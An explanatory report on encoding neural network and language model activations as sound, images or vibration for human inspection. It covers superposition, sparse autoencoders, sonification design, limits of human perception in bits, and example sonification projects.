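# Turning neural network activations into sound, pictures and touch for human inspection

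## What does it mean to see, hear or feel a neural network's activations?

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by computing a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Anyone with access to the network can print them, but the printout is a long list of unlabelled decimals, and nobody can tell from reading it what the network is doing. People have therefore tried playing activations as sound or drawing them, and some have proposed feeding them to the skin as vibration. As early as 1991, Jeffrey Elman was tracing how the internal values of a small network changed as it processed a sentence word by word, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

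### A network small enough to write out

Take a picture with only two pixels, left and right, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a network whose job is to detect an edge between them. Between input and output sits one layer of three units. Each unit adds and subtracts the inputs and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative:

- unit 1 = max(0, left − right)
- unit 2 = max(0, right − left)
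- unit 3 = max(0, left + right − 0.5)

The output is unit 1 + unit 2 − half of unit 3, and anything above zero counts as an edge. (In a real network, training finds the multipliers. Here they are hand-picked.)

| Picture (left, right) | Activation vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | (0.7, 0, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | (0, 0.7, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | −0.25 |

This report is about the activation vectors in the middle column. An activation vector is the list of all the activations at one place in the network for one input. The network produces the same output, 0.4, for the first two pictures, but it computes that output differently, and only the activation vectors show the difference.

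Language models work on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and then passes the list through layer after layer. In the usual design each layer adds something to the list it receives:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the activation vector for one token after layer $\ell$. The attention part mostly brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms what is already there. Barez and colleagues describe the running sum, called the residual stream, as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to.

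The lists are long. According to the model card for *Kimi K3*, this model from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers and hidden states of 7,168 numbers. Processing one token therefore produces about 667,000 numbers in hidden states alone. Reading a single hidden state aloud, at one number a second, would take about two hours. Smaller open models of 2026 have hidden states of 2,304 to 4,096 numbers, according to *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026). But a larger model does not need longer hidden states. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with a quarter of Kimi K3's parameters and hidden states of the same length.

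### Why reading one unit at a time fails

Every unit in the two-pixel network has a plain meaning. Unit 1, for example, measures how much brighter the left side is than the right. If large networks were like that, a patient person could inspect one by labeling each unit once and then watching the labeled units.

They mostly aren't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The field's word for such a unit is polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has units, where a feature is a property of the input (written in French, mentions a dog) that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activation vectors. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,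 write the hidden vector as a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n$$

For example, two units can represent three features whose directions are as far apart as possible, at 120 degrees to one another: $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $w_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. Unit 1 changes whenever any of the three features appears, so an observer cannot tell from its value alone which one did. The features can still be recovered by measuring $h$ along each direction and setting negative values to zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, then $h = (1, 0)$ and the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, the right answer. If the first two are both present at strength 1, the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half their strength. The overlap between directions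 causes such errors, which Shi and colleagues call interference, and the scheme works well only when few features are present at once.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can have perfectly separate feature directions and still have polysemantic units, because the directions do not line up with the units. There is no particular reason for them to line up in the residual stream, because none of the model's operations there single out individual coordinates. Coordinate 512 need not mean anything by itself, so if each of the 7,168 coordinates is assigned its own note or pixel, a single note or pixel need not mean anything either.

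A sparse autoencoder is the standard attempt at a remedy. It is a second network, which researchers train on activation vectors collected from the first. Its encoder rewrites a vector $h$ as a much longer list $z$, usually several times as long, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total size of the entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. One popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries, commonly between 32 and 150. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, nearly all nonzero, might become a list of 32,768 numbers, of which about a hundred are nonzero. Each entry stands for a candidate feature, which a person or another model then names by looking at the texts that activate it most.

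Sparse autoencoder features are attractive for sensory displays because a hundred named things are easier to present than thousands of nameless ones, but the names are less reliable than they look. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Features can also fail to activate when they should. A feature for "starts with S" may stay inactive on the token "short" because a narrower feature for that word has taken over part of its direction. Worse, Shi and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A display built on these features has the same problems, and people can't detect them from the sound or picture alone.

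### From a vector to a stimulus

A sensory encoding is a function $F$ that takes an activation vector $h$ and returns a stimulus $s = F(h)$, such as a sound, a picture or a pattern of vibration. The designer fixes $F$ in advance, so the same vector always gives the same stimulus.

We can turn the two-pixel network's activations into sound by giving each unit its own note and using its activation to set the loudness. The first picture produces notes 1 and 3, the second produces notes 2 and 3, and the grey one produces only note 3. Three grey squares on a screen or three buzzers on the forearm would work as well. A person who knows the rule can tell the first two pictures apart, which nobody could do from the output.

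This is easy with three numbers, but with 7,168, information gets lost in two places. $F$ may map different vectors to the same stimulus, and must do so if it reduces thousands of numbers to a handful of notes. The person may then fail to notice a difference that the stimulus does contain. Conversely, a poorly designed $F$ can turn a numerically trivial change into a startling one.

The field with the most developed thinking about such functions is sonification, the rule-governed use of non-speech sound to convey data. Hermann (2008), in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Sonification and Auditory Display*, set out four requirements that separate it from other organised sound:

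1. The sound reflects objective properties or relations in the data.
2. The transformation is systematic: there is a precise definition of how the data change the sound.
3. The result is reproducible. The same data and the same user actions give a structurally identical sound.
4. The system works with different data, and repeatedly with the same data.

Some randomness is allowed, provided the designer declares it. Hermann offered this as a working definition and said it was incomplete, but it helps classify examples. A composer who feeds a network's activations into a synthesiser and then adjusts the output by ear until it sounds good has probably broken the second requirement, and perhaps the fourth. Hermann calls the result "data-inspired music". It may be worth hearing, but a listener cannot infer the network's activations from it. The four requirements are not specific to sound, and a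 picture or touch pattern that fails them is just as hard to learn from.

Audification, one kind of sonification, plays a series of data values directly as a sound wave, shifted into the audible range if necessary. *Theory of Sonification* (Walker and Nees, 2011) cites work in which listeners used it to sort seismic events with over 90% accuracy. The values must have a meaningful order, so audification suits one unit's activation over successive tokens but not the coordinates of a single hidden state, which have no such order.

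In parameter mapping, data values control properties of a sound such as pitch, loudness or duration, as in the three-note example. The designer has to reduce the data to few enough dimensions for people to perceive. In model-based sonification, the data instead determine how a virtual object is built, and the object stays silent until the user strikes or shakes it. In one of Hermann's demonstrations, the object consists of measurements of 150 iris flowers, and the user sends a shock wave through them from a chosen point. Flowers of different species ring differently, and the listener can use the delay after the initial noise to judge how far away they are.

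### Three things that go by the same name

Articles about "seeing what a network sees" or "hearing a network think" can describe quite different procedures, so evidence for one procedure is not evidence for another.

Sensory encoding in the sense above presents the activations themselves, and it can be as simple as a table. *Summit* (2019) describes ActiVis, an interactive table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, which lets users compare activation patterns across images. The display changes with every input because the activations do.

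Feature visualisation instead generates an input that strongly excites a chosen unit. This produces a synthetic image (or, in an audio network, a sound) of the kind the unit responds to, and it does not depend on what the network is currently processing. A related procedure filters a real input, keeping or marking only the parts that mattered to a unit or to the output. Marking the parts that most influenced the output produces an attribution map. In both procedures the person sees or hears an input, and the activations are used only to choose it. This is easy to miss with sound. A clip of clear speech "from inside" a speech network may be a filtered recording that sounds like speech because the original recording was of someone speaking.

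The third procedure translates activations into words. The logit lens, an early and simple version, applies a language model's final step to a hidden state from the middle of the model, which shows the tokens that state already makes most likely. Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that one model receives the vector and writes a text about it, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Readers need no training to understand the result, but they have to trust that the translation is accurate.

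For unit 1 of the two-pixel network on the first picture, the three procedures give a note at loudness 0.7, an image with a white left pixel and a black right one, and the phrase "left is brighter than right". Only the note conveys the value 0.7, but the image and the phrase are much easier to understand.

### What inspection is for

Whether turning activations into sound, pictures or touch works depends on what someone wants to use it for. Four uses come up often: finding a network's errors, comparing how it handles two inputs, noticing unusual activity inside it, and predicting what it will do next or on an input nobody has tried. The safety case for looking inside a network rests largely on the last two. Barez and colleagues argue that outputs alone may not reveal a model's hidden intentions, and that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one.

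These uses differ in what the person has to do. Walker and Nees distinguish monitoring, where the listener waits for a sound whose meaning is already known, from exploration, where no catalogue of known sounds exists. Monitoring is easier. Spotting an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour in a new model is exploration, so success at recognising ten rehearsed sounds is weak evidence that a listener can do it. Comparison is hard in a different way, because the listener must remember one sound while judging another.

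A fair test also needs a baseline. Listening to a classifier's activations for signs of a coming mistake is useful only if the listener predicts mistakes better than someone who sees just the classifier's output and confidence score. Access to activations does not guarantee an advantage. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents with only the transcripts.

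Perceiving an activation, even clearly, shows little about the network's computation. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from a feature's presence in the hidden state to an explanation of what the network computes. Hearing a feature become active is evidence for the lower end of that scale, because the network may carry the information without ever using it. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention, in which someone changes the activation, runs the network again, and checks whether the output changes.

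## How much of an activation vector can human senses take in?

Even if a designer gives every coordinate of a hidden state its own note, so that the encoding discards nothing, a listener will miss most of the information. Psychologists have measured how much people miss since the early 1950s, usually in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely alternatives, two bits among four, and three among eight. A person's channel capacity for a kind of stimulus is the most information they can reliably take from it, however finely an experimenter varies the stimulus.

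### Naming a tone and telling two apart

In the basic experiment, a listener learns to call a set of tones 1, 2, 3 and so on. The experimenter plays them one at a time in random order, and the listener names each one with nothing to compare it to. Psychologists call this absolute judgement. The information that gets through is

$$I = H(\text{tone}) - H(\text{tone} \mid \text{answer})$$

where the first term is the uncertainty about which tone will come, and the second is the uncertainty left once the listener has answered. With eight equally likely tones and no errors, each answer transmits three bits. Errors reduce that.

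Irwin Pollack asked listeners to identify tones between 100 and 8,000 hertz (cycles per second). They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. As he added tones, the information in their answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to naming six tones perfectly. Spreading the tones over a wider range hardly helped. Listeners who could identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another could not identify all ten together.

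In 1956 the psychologist George Miller collected results like this for many kinds of stimulus:

| What the person judges | Capacity (bits) | Categories named without error |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 8 or 9 |
| Brightness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Length of a line | 2.6 to 3.0 | 6 to 8 |
| Position of a pointer on a scale | 3.2 to 3.9 | 9 to 15 |
| Place of a vibration on the chest | 2.8 | 7 |
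| Strength of a vibration on the chest | 2.0 | 4 |

Miller's average was 2.6 bits, and he found the narrowness of the range more striking than the differences within it. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*, a 2021 paper, gives a similar average of around 2.5 bits over many studies, but notes that opinions vary on how successful this use of information theory was. However, some people with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 notes, and long training can improve other judgements.

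People are far better at hearing that two sounds differ than at identifying a single sound. The just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect, is about 2 to 5 hertz for a 1,000 hertz tone in a practised listener, and roughly 1 decibel for loudness. If listeners could detect steps of half a percent everywhere between 100 and 8,000 hertz, that range would hold about 880 distinguishable pitches. The true number is lower because sensitivity falls off towards both ends, but it is still in the hundreds, while the same listener can name only six pitches.

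Listeners can use fine steps in pitch or loudness when they play two hidden states back to back to compare how a model handles two inputs, but not when they have to recognise a state heard on its own. If loudness conveys one unit's activation, stored at 256 possible levels, a listener who hears a single state can identify about five levels.

### Adding dimensions

Varying several properties of a stimulus at once conveys more information, but less than the sum of what each property conveys alone. People judging pitch and loudness together transmitted 3.1 bits, although the separate capacities add up to 4.8 bits. People judging the position of a dot in a square transmitted 4.6 bits, compared with 6.5 bits for two separate judgements of position along a line.

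Pollack and Lawrence Ficks got the best result in Miller's collection, using tones that varied in six properties: frequency, loudness, rate of interruption, the fraction of time the sound was on, total duration and direction. Each property had five settings, which makes 15,625 different sounds, or 13.9 bits if all are equally likely. Listeners rated each property separately and transmitted 7.2 bits, equivalent to recognising about 150 sounds without error. That is 1.2 bits per property, slightly more than the one bit needed to tell high from low.

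Pollack and Ficks also tried eight properties with only two settings each. Listeners transmitted 6.9 bits out of a possible 8. The two sets of sounds differed in other ways too, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the extra settings in the six-property tones added little information. For a hidden state, many coarse properties seem likely to work better than a few finely graded ones. Nobody knew in 1956 whether one could keep adding properties indefinitely, and even the 10 to 15 dimensions allowed by some sonification guidelines are far fewer than 4,096.

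Conversely, a designer can use several properties to show one number. When the size, brightness and hue of a square varied together, observers transmitted 4.1 bits, compared with about 2.7 for one property alone. This makes sense if one activation matters much more than the others.

Dimensions don't simply add up, partly because people can't always attend to one and ignore another. Wendell Garner called two dimensions integral if they interfere in this way and separable if they don't. In experiments he published with Gary Felfoldy in 1970, people sorted colour samples by lightness more slowly when saturation varied independently, and faster when it varied in step with lightness. The size of a circle and the angle of a line drawn across it showed neither effect. So people may misread both features if a display uses lightness for one and saturation for the other.

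Pitch and loudness also interfere with each other. John Neuhoff, Gregory Kramer and Joseph Wayand reported in 2002 that listeners judged a change in the data as larger when pitch and loudness moved in the same direction than when they moved in opposite directions. Loudness also depends on frequency. At moderate levels, a 100-hertz tone needs over 20 decibels more sound pressure than a 1,000-hertz tone to sound equally loud. In the three-note encoding of the two-pixel network, an activation of 0.7 would sound quieter on a low note than on a high one unless the designer corrected for it.

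### Thousands of notes at once

The inner ear works roughly like a bank of overlapping filters, each responding to a narrow range of frequencies called a critical band. About 24 of these bands, laid side by side, cover the range of hearing. They are around 100 hertz wide at low frequencies and wider at higher ones. Two tones are fairly easy to hear separately if they fall in different bands, but within the same band they tend to fuse into one rough or pulsing sound. A much louder tone can also mask a quieter one in the same band, making it inaudible.

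A chord with one note for each number in a 4,096-number hidden state would put about 170 notes in each band. A listener could hear the chord's overall timbre, and perhaps which bands are strong, but not the individual notes. A very large activation could also produce a note loud enough to mask nearby notes, especially higher ones, because masking spreads upwards in frequency more than downwards. Playing the notes one after another could avoid masking, but at ten notes a second it would take nearly seven minutes to play one token at one layer.

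Sounds that change over time are easier to keep apart, because listeners group related sounds into streams, which are sequences that seem to come from one source, like a single voice in a crowd. David Huron found in 1989 that musically trained listeners counting the voices in organ music became much less accurate once a fourth voice entered. Organ voices all have a similar timbre, though, and a designer can choose sounds that differ more. Jonathan Schuett, Bruce Walker and two colleagues did so for an audible weather report, with variables including temperature, humidity, wind speed and wind direction, and showed that listeners could understand five variables played together.

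Following five simultaneous streams is an encouraging result, but the listeners knew what each sound stood for, and weather is familiar. A sparse autoencoder feature with an approximate label is harder to follow. The number of streams people can follow also varies with the sounds, the question and the person. *Measuring the Effects of Display Design and Individual Differences* (Schuett, 2019) is a dissertation on this variation. It is realistic to plan for a handful of simultaneous streams, but not for a hundred.

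### What a picture can carry

Vision has a large advantage because a display can spread numbers out in space. A grid of 64 by 64 small squares shows 4,096 numbers on a corner of a screen, and a viewer can look back at any of them. Each coloured square can convey at most three independent numbers, because the eye has three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, called cones, and reduces any mixture of wavelengths to three responses. Rita Halsey and Alphonse Chapanis estimated that people could identify only 11 to 15 colours of equal luminance, which is about 3.6 bits.

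William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked the ways of drawing a quantity by how accurately people read them. Their 1984 ranking, from best to worst, runs:

1. position along a common scale
2. position along separate but identical scales
3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

The experiments covered only part of this list, and the lower ranks were based on theory and earlier findings. Participants judged what percentage one marked quantity was of another. Their errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for length as for position, and about twice as large for angle as for position.

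A grid of shaded squares uses position to show which coordinate a number belongs to and shading, which is at the bottom of the ranking, to show how big the number is. People could read sizes much more accurately from a bar chart, but a screen 3,840 pixels wide has less than one pixel for each of 4,096 bars, so a designer has to give up either precision or coverage.

A viewer also doesn't see the whole grid sharply at once, because resolution drops steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze. People feel that they see detail everywhere because they find it wherever they look. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) suggest testing this by staring at one letter on a page and counting how many letters on either side are still recognisable.

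Displays that change are worse. In 1997 Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark alternated a photograph with an altered copy, showing a blank screen for 80 milliseconds between them. Viewers who knew that something was changing often needed more than ten seconds to find it, particularly when the change was away from the main subject. Psychologists call this change blindness. Normally a change produces a flicker that draws the eye, but the blank screen produced flicker everywhere. A grid redrawn for each new token has the same problem, because thousands of squares change together and none stands out. Software would have to detect and mark the changes that matter, and it would then be doing a good part of the inspection in the person's place.

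### What the skin can carry

Touch can also convey information by position, but its spatial resolution is coarse over most of the body. People can distinguish two contact points about 2 millimetres apart on the fingertip, but on the forearm or back the points must be around 40 millimetres apart. A 64-by-64 grid of contacts at 40-millimetre spacing would cover more than six square metres, while an adult has about two square metres of skin.

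Vibration gives each contact a few more properties to vary. The usable range is roughly 10 to 500 hertz, and people are most sensitive around 250. They need a difference of about 20 percent to feel a change in frequency, while the ear needs less than half a percent. Frank Geldard placed vibrators on people's chests and found that a good observer could identify about four strengths, five durations and seven locations. If these judgements didn't interfere with one another, they would give 140 patterns, or 7.1 bits, close to what Pollack and Ficks got from sound. They probably do interfere, and Geldard used only three strengths, three durations and five locations, or 45 patterns, when he designed an alphabet of vibrations.

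### From bits per judgement to bits per second

All these capacities are for a single judgement with no time limit. A running language model keeps producing new activations, so we also need the rate, which is the information transmitted divided by the time taken.

Zheng and Meister gathered rates for many human activities and concluded that people operate at about 10 bits a second. Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is close to the 1,024 possibilities that 10 bits can distinguish.

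To check whether slow finger movements set the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at people who inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements. A record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, which means taking in about 12 bits a second with hardly any movement. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards reached 18 bits a second. In laboratory tasks where people respond to one of several signals, the rate was about 5.

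Their own table also has higher entries, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech. The speech figure comes from Christophe Coupé and colleagues, who in 2019 compared 17 languages and found that speakers of languages with less information per syllable make up for it by talking faster. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) compares this rate with Bergey and DeDeo's word-level estimate of about 13 bits a second. The estimates differ mostly because Coupé's team assumed that a listener predicts each syllable only from the one before. Real listeners use the whole sentence and the situation, so each syllable gives them less new information.

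Deliberate choices about unfamiliar stimuli may be slower still. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them. They estimated a capacity of 3 to 4 bits a second for the processes that select and prioritise information, based on the point at which accuracy fell. Learning to interpret an unfamiliar display is probably closer to this task than to fluent reading.

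The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied to Zheng and Meister in 2025 under the title "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". Sauerbrei had already explained the central objection to The New York Times (2024), saying that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement, such as keeping one's balance, and that including it would raise the rate a great deal. He accepted the argument for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026) similarly argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, an essay on brain-computer interfaces, that the 10 bits include choices, such as which face of the cube to turn next, but not the finger positions, muscle forces and corrections that carry out the turn.

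The objection is fair about brains, but it matters little for someone inspecting a model, because the low figures describe conscious reports, and "this answer is going wrong" is a conscious report. So 10 bits a second, or 40 with generous counting, is a reasonable limit to assume on what an inspector can report, though it doesn't measure everything the inspector's senses receive.

### The bit rate of a language model

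Take a language model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and store each number with 8 bits. One hidden state is then

$$4{,}096 \times 8 = 32{,}768 \text{ bits}$$

The hidden states for one token at all 32 layers come to 1,048,576 bits. If the model produces ten tokens a second, a little faster than most people read, the total is about 10.5 million bits a second.

A rate of 10 bits a second is a poor measure of how much of an activation vector a person can take in, because using it means assuming that every stored bit is new to the person and that people perceive only what they report. At that rate, a person would need almost an hour to take in one hidden state and twelve days to take in one second of the model's output, which is about a million times too slow to keep up.

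Activations are highly redundant. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. In one sense nearly all of the 10.5 million bits are redundant, because the model's weights are fixed and the text so far determines every activation. If the model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each new token adds at most 17 bits, so ten tokens a second add at most 170 bits a second. People want to inspect activations because they can't run the model in their heads to work them out from the text.

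A sparse autoencoder gives a more useful estimate. Suppose it rewrites the hidden state as 100 active features out of 32,768. Specifying which 100 are active takes about 975 bits, and giving each a strength on an eight-step scale takes another 300. The total is about 1,300 bits instead of 32,768, though this leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. A single layer still produces 13,000 bits a second. Some features tend to occur together or stay active from one token to the next, which would reduce the rate further, but it would have to fall by a factor of several hundred to match what a person can take in.

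The senses also receive far more than people report. Zheng and Meister estimate that the cones of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second and the optic nerve up to 100 million, ten times the rate of the model in the example. So a screen could, in principle, deliver the raw numbers to the brain, but the viewer wouldn't necessarily understand them. Two frames of television static differ in thousands of places that a good eye can see, yet a viewer shown one of them can't tell a minute later which it was. The visual system is good at finding structure, such as an edge or a face, and can do this over a whole scene at once. An encoding can therefore use some of that larger capacity if it turns a meaningful pattern in the activations into a visible shape, but not if it scatters the pattern across unrelated squares.

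A few bits may also be enough for inspection. Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a lot because speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, which the words only need to update. Similarly, an inspector who knows a model well might learn a good deal from a single tone. An alarm that distinguishes normal from abnormal activity needs at most one bit per token, or 10 bits a second in this example, and less if the alarm rarely sounds.

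But a person or program must select those bits before they reach the observer. A designer building a monitoring tool can keep the relevant activations and drop the rest. When the goal is exploration, a rule that discards 99.9 percent of the data may discard the one thing worth finding, and neither later processing nor closer attention can recover it.

Letting the inspector choose which activations to examine helps to some extent. One second of the example model's activity contains about 1.3 million activations, and 21 yes-or-no choices are enough to reach any one of them. At 10 bits a second, that takes about two seconds, provided the inspector knows which choice to make at each step.

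## How are a language model's activations turned into sound, and what do listeners hear?

Someone who turns a language model's activations into sound does most of the selection before anyone listens, by choosing which layer to play, which numbers to keep and what each number controls in the sound. Most people who have tried this are artists, students and hobbyists. They have made these choices in many ways but have hardly tested what listeners can learn from the result.

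### The steps from hidden state to sound

*LLM Sonification*, by tedkyi, is a simple and complete example. It turns the activations of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, into music. The user types a prompt, and a flute, a clarinet and strings each play one note per word over a bass drone. The flute's notes come from layer 0, the clarinet's from layer 6 and the strings' from layer 12.

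Those layers hold different kinds of information. GPT-2's layer 0 is the hidden state before any attention, so it depends only on the word and its position in the prompt. If "bank" is the fifth word, the flute plays the same note for it whether the prompt is about rivers or loans, and only the clarinet and strings can change with the context. Later layers also differ from one another. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) ran the prompt "the capital of France is" through a model and checked at each layer which tokens in the vocabulary had hidden states most like that of the last word. At 12 percent of the model's depth, the nearest tokens included "capital", "city" and "currency". By 38 percent they included London, Madrid and Paris, but Paris didn't dominate until near 75 percent. A sound made from an early layer might therefore convey the topic of the answer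 but not the answer itself.

The designer also has to choose which token's hidden state to turn into sound. BERT, a 2018 Google model that processes a whole sentence at once, adds a special token at the start whose hidden state summarises the sentence. Models that write text have no such token, and each hidden state depends only on the tokens so far. With these models, the designer can play the last token's hidden state, average several, or play them all in turn.

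The next step is normalisation, which means rescaling the activations to a range that suits the sound. Bad rescaling can make different values sound almost the same. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) discusses a finding by Tim Dettmers that a few coordinates in large models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Suppose four coordinates have the values 0.9, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and a fifth is 20. If the designer divides everything by the largest value and lets one unit equal one octave, the first four notes all fall within three-quarters of a semitone. Rescaling each coordinate by its own average and spread solves this, but it makes a coordinate that barely varies as prominent as one that varies a lot.

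Averages and spreads have to come from somewhere, and a live system can't wait for the end of the text to calculate them. So tedkyi runs GPT-2 on about 1,000 varied sentences beforehand. The program uses the same sentences to reduce the number of dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The score on component $k$ is

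$$c_k = (h - \bar h) \cdot p_k$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state and $p_k$ is the direction. The program keeps 16 components per layer, while GPT-2's hidden states at this size have 768 numbers.

The scores then have to control the properties of a sound. A note has a pitch, a loudness, a duration and the timbre of its instrument, so one flute note can't convey 16 scores separately.

Finally, a hidden state has no duration, so the designer has to choose what the passage of time in the sound represents. In tedkyi's program, time follows the words of the prompt. It can also follow the layers. In one piece from Vigier's unfinished project, also called *LLM Sonification*, a prompt passes through all 19 layers of a small Gemma model from Google. Each token has a fixed frequency, and its loudness follows the length of its hidden state vector, so listeners hear each token get louder or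 quieter from layer to layer. *Listening to Black Boxes* (Yu, 2026) starts from the same idea, since a language model's repeated structure gives its internal values a natural order for playing them. Yu, a student, also wants to know whether a well-trained model sounds more beautiful, but the project description gives no results.

### One vector, three sounds

The four coordinates from the normalisation example are enough to show how much depends on the mapping. Take the vector

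$$v = (0.9,\ -0.3,\ 0.1,\ 0.6)$$

Audification usually plays 44,100 values a second, so four numbers last less than a tenth of a millisecond and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers lasts only 93 milliseconds. The designer can loop the vector to get a steady tone. If the four numbers repeat 440 times a second and the player smooths the steps, the loop produces a 440-hertz tone and a second tone an octave higher at 29 percent of the first one's strength.

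A pitch formula turns each number into a note. With

$$f = 440 \times 2^{x}$$

an activation of 0 gives 440 hertz, and each additional unit raises the note by an octave. Played in order, $v$ becomes a four-note melody at 821, 357, 472 and 667 hertz.

A strongest-index mapping gives each coordinate a fixed note and plays only the notes of the largest values, so the listener hears which coordinates are largest but not how large they are. If the four coordinates have notes at 200, 400, 600 and 800 hertz and the mapping plays the notes of the three largest values, $v$ becomes a chord of 200, 600 and 800 hertz.

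Now rotate the first two coordinates by 45 degrees:

$$\left(\frac{0.9 + 0.3}{\sqrt 2},\ \frac{0.9 - 0.3}{\sqrt 2}\right) = (0.849,\ 0.424)$$

The other two coordinates stay as they are. All three sounds change:

| Mapping | Sound of (0.9, −0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | Sound of (0.849, 0.424, 0.1, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Audification, looped | 440 Hz, octave at 29% strength | weaker 440 Hz, octave at 5% strength |
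| Pitch formula | 821, 357, 472, 667 Hz | 792, 590, 472, 667 Hz |
| Three strongest indices | 200, 600, 800 Hz | 200, 400, 800 Hz |

The melody changes most: its second note is almost nine semitones higher, and a tune that went down, up, up now goes down, down, up. If the rule had picked only the two largest values, the chord would have stayed the same, so a mapping that uses only the positions of the strongest values hides some rotations completely.

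Yet the rotation preserves lengths and angles. The length of $v$ is still 1.127. The rotation turns a second vector, $w = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$, into $(0, 0.707, 0, 0)$, and the angle between $v$ and $w$ is 68 degrees before and after. Measuring similarity between hidden states by distance or angle would therefore give the same result.

Rounding pitches to a musical scale also loses information. *LLM Forest Orchestra*, a web program that turns hidden states and attention patterns into music files, lets users choose scales from pentatonic (five notes per octave) to chromatic (twelve). On a pentatonic scale of A, C, D, E and G, the first notes of the two melodies, 821 and 792 hertz, both round to the same G. The program also has a quick mode that uses mock data instead of a real model, so pieces made in that mode contain no information about any network.

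### Why a model is only partly indifferent to its axes

Rotating the hidden states changes nothing in the model's output, provided someone also adjusts the weights. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds the first two coordinates of $v$ and gets 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. After the rotation, the unit can get the same 0.6 by ignoring the first coordinate and multiplying the second, 0.424, by 1.414. In general, if $R$ is a rotation and $W$ a matrix of weights that acts on the hidden state, then

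$$(hR)(R^{\mathsf T}W) = hW$$

because $R$ and its transpose $R^{\mathsf T}$ cancel. *ARO* (2026) explains that the cancellation is exact for a whole transformer if the same rotation applies to the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix. The model must also use a common kind of normalisation, RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its overall size. Elhage and colleagues tried this on a model with 200 million parameters. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by much less than it does between two training runs with different random starts.

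Engineers perform such rotations for practical reasons. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a chip that stores activations with only 8 bits. A few huge coordinates used up the available range, and a translation model on the chip produced nonsense. A rotation that spread those values over all the coordinates raised the signal-to-noise ratio from about 24 to 36 decibels and restored the correct translation. At full precision, the model computes the same output with or without the rotation, but a sound based on its raw coordinates would be quite different in each case.

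If the axes were arbitrary, large features would spread over many coordinates, and a huge value in any single coordinate would be very unlikely. Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer of their model had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, whose magnitude sometimes exceeded 6. They also calculated kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution lies in its extremes. Features in random directions should give coordinates with a kurtosis of 3, the value for a bell curve. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so training had favoured the original axes.

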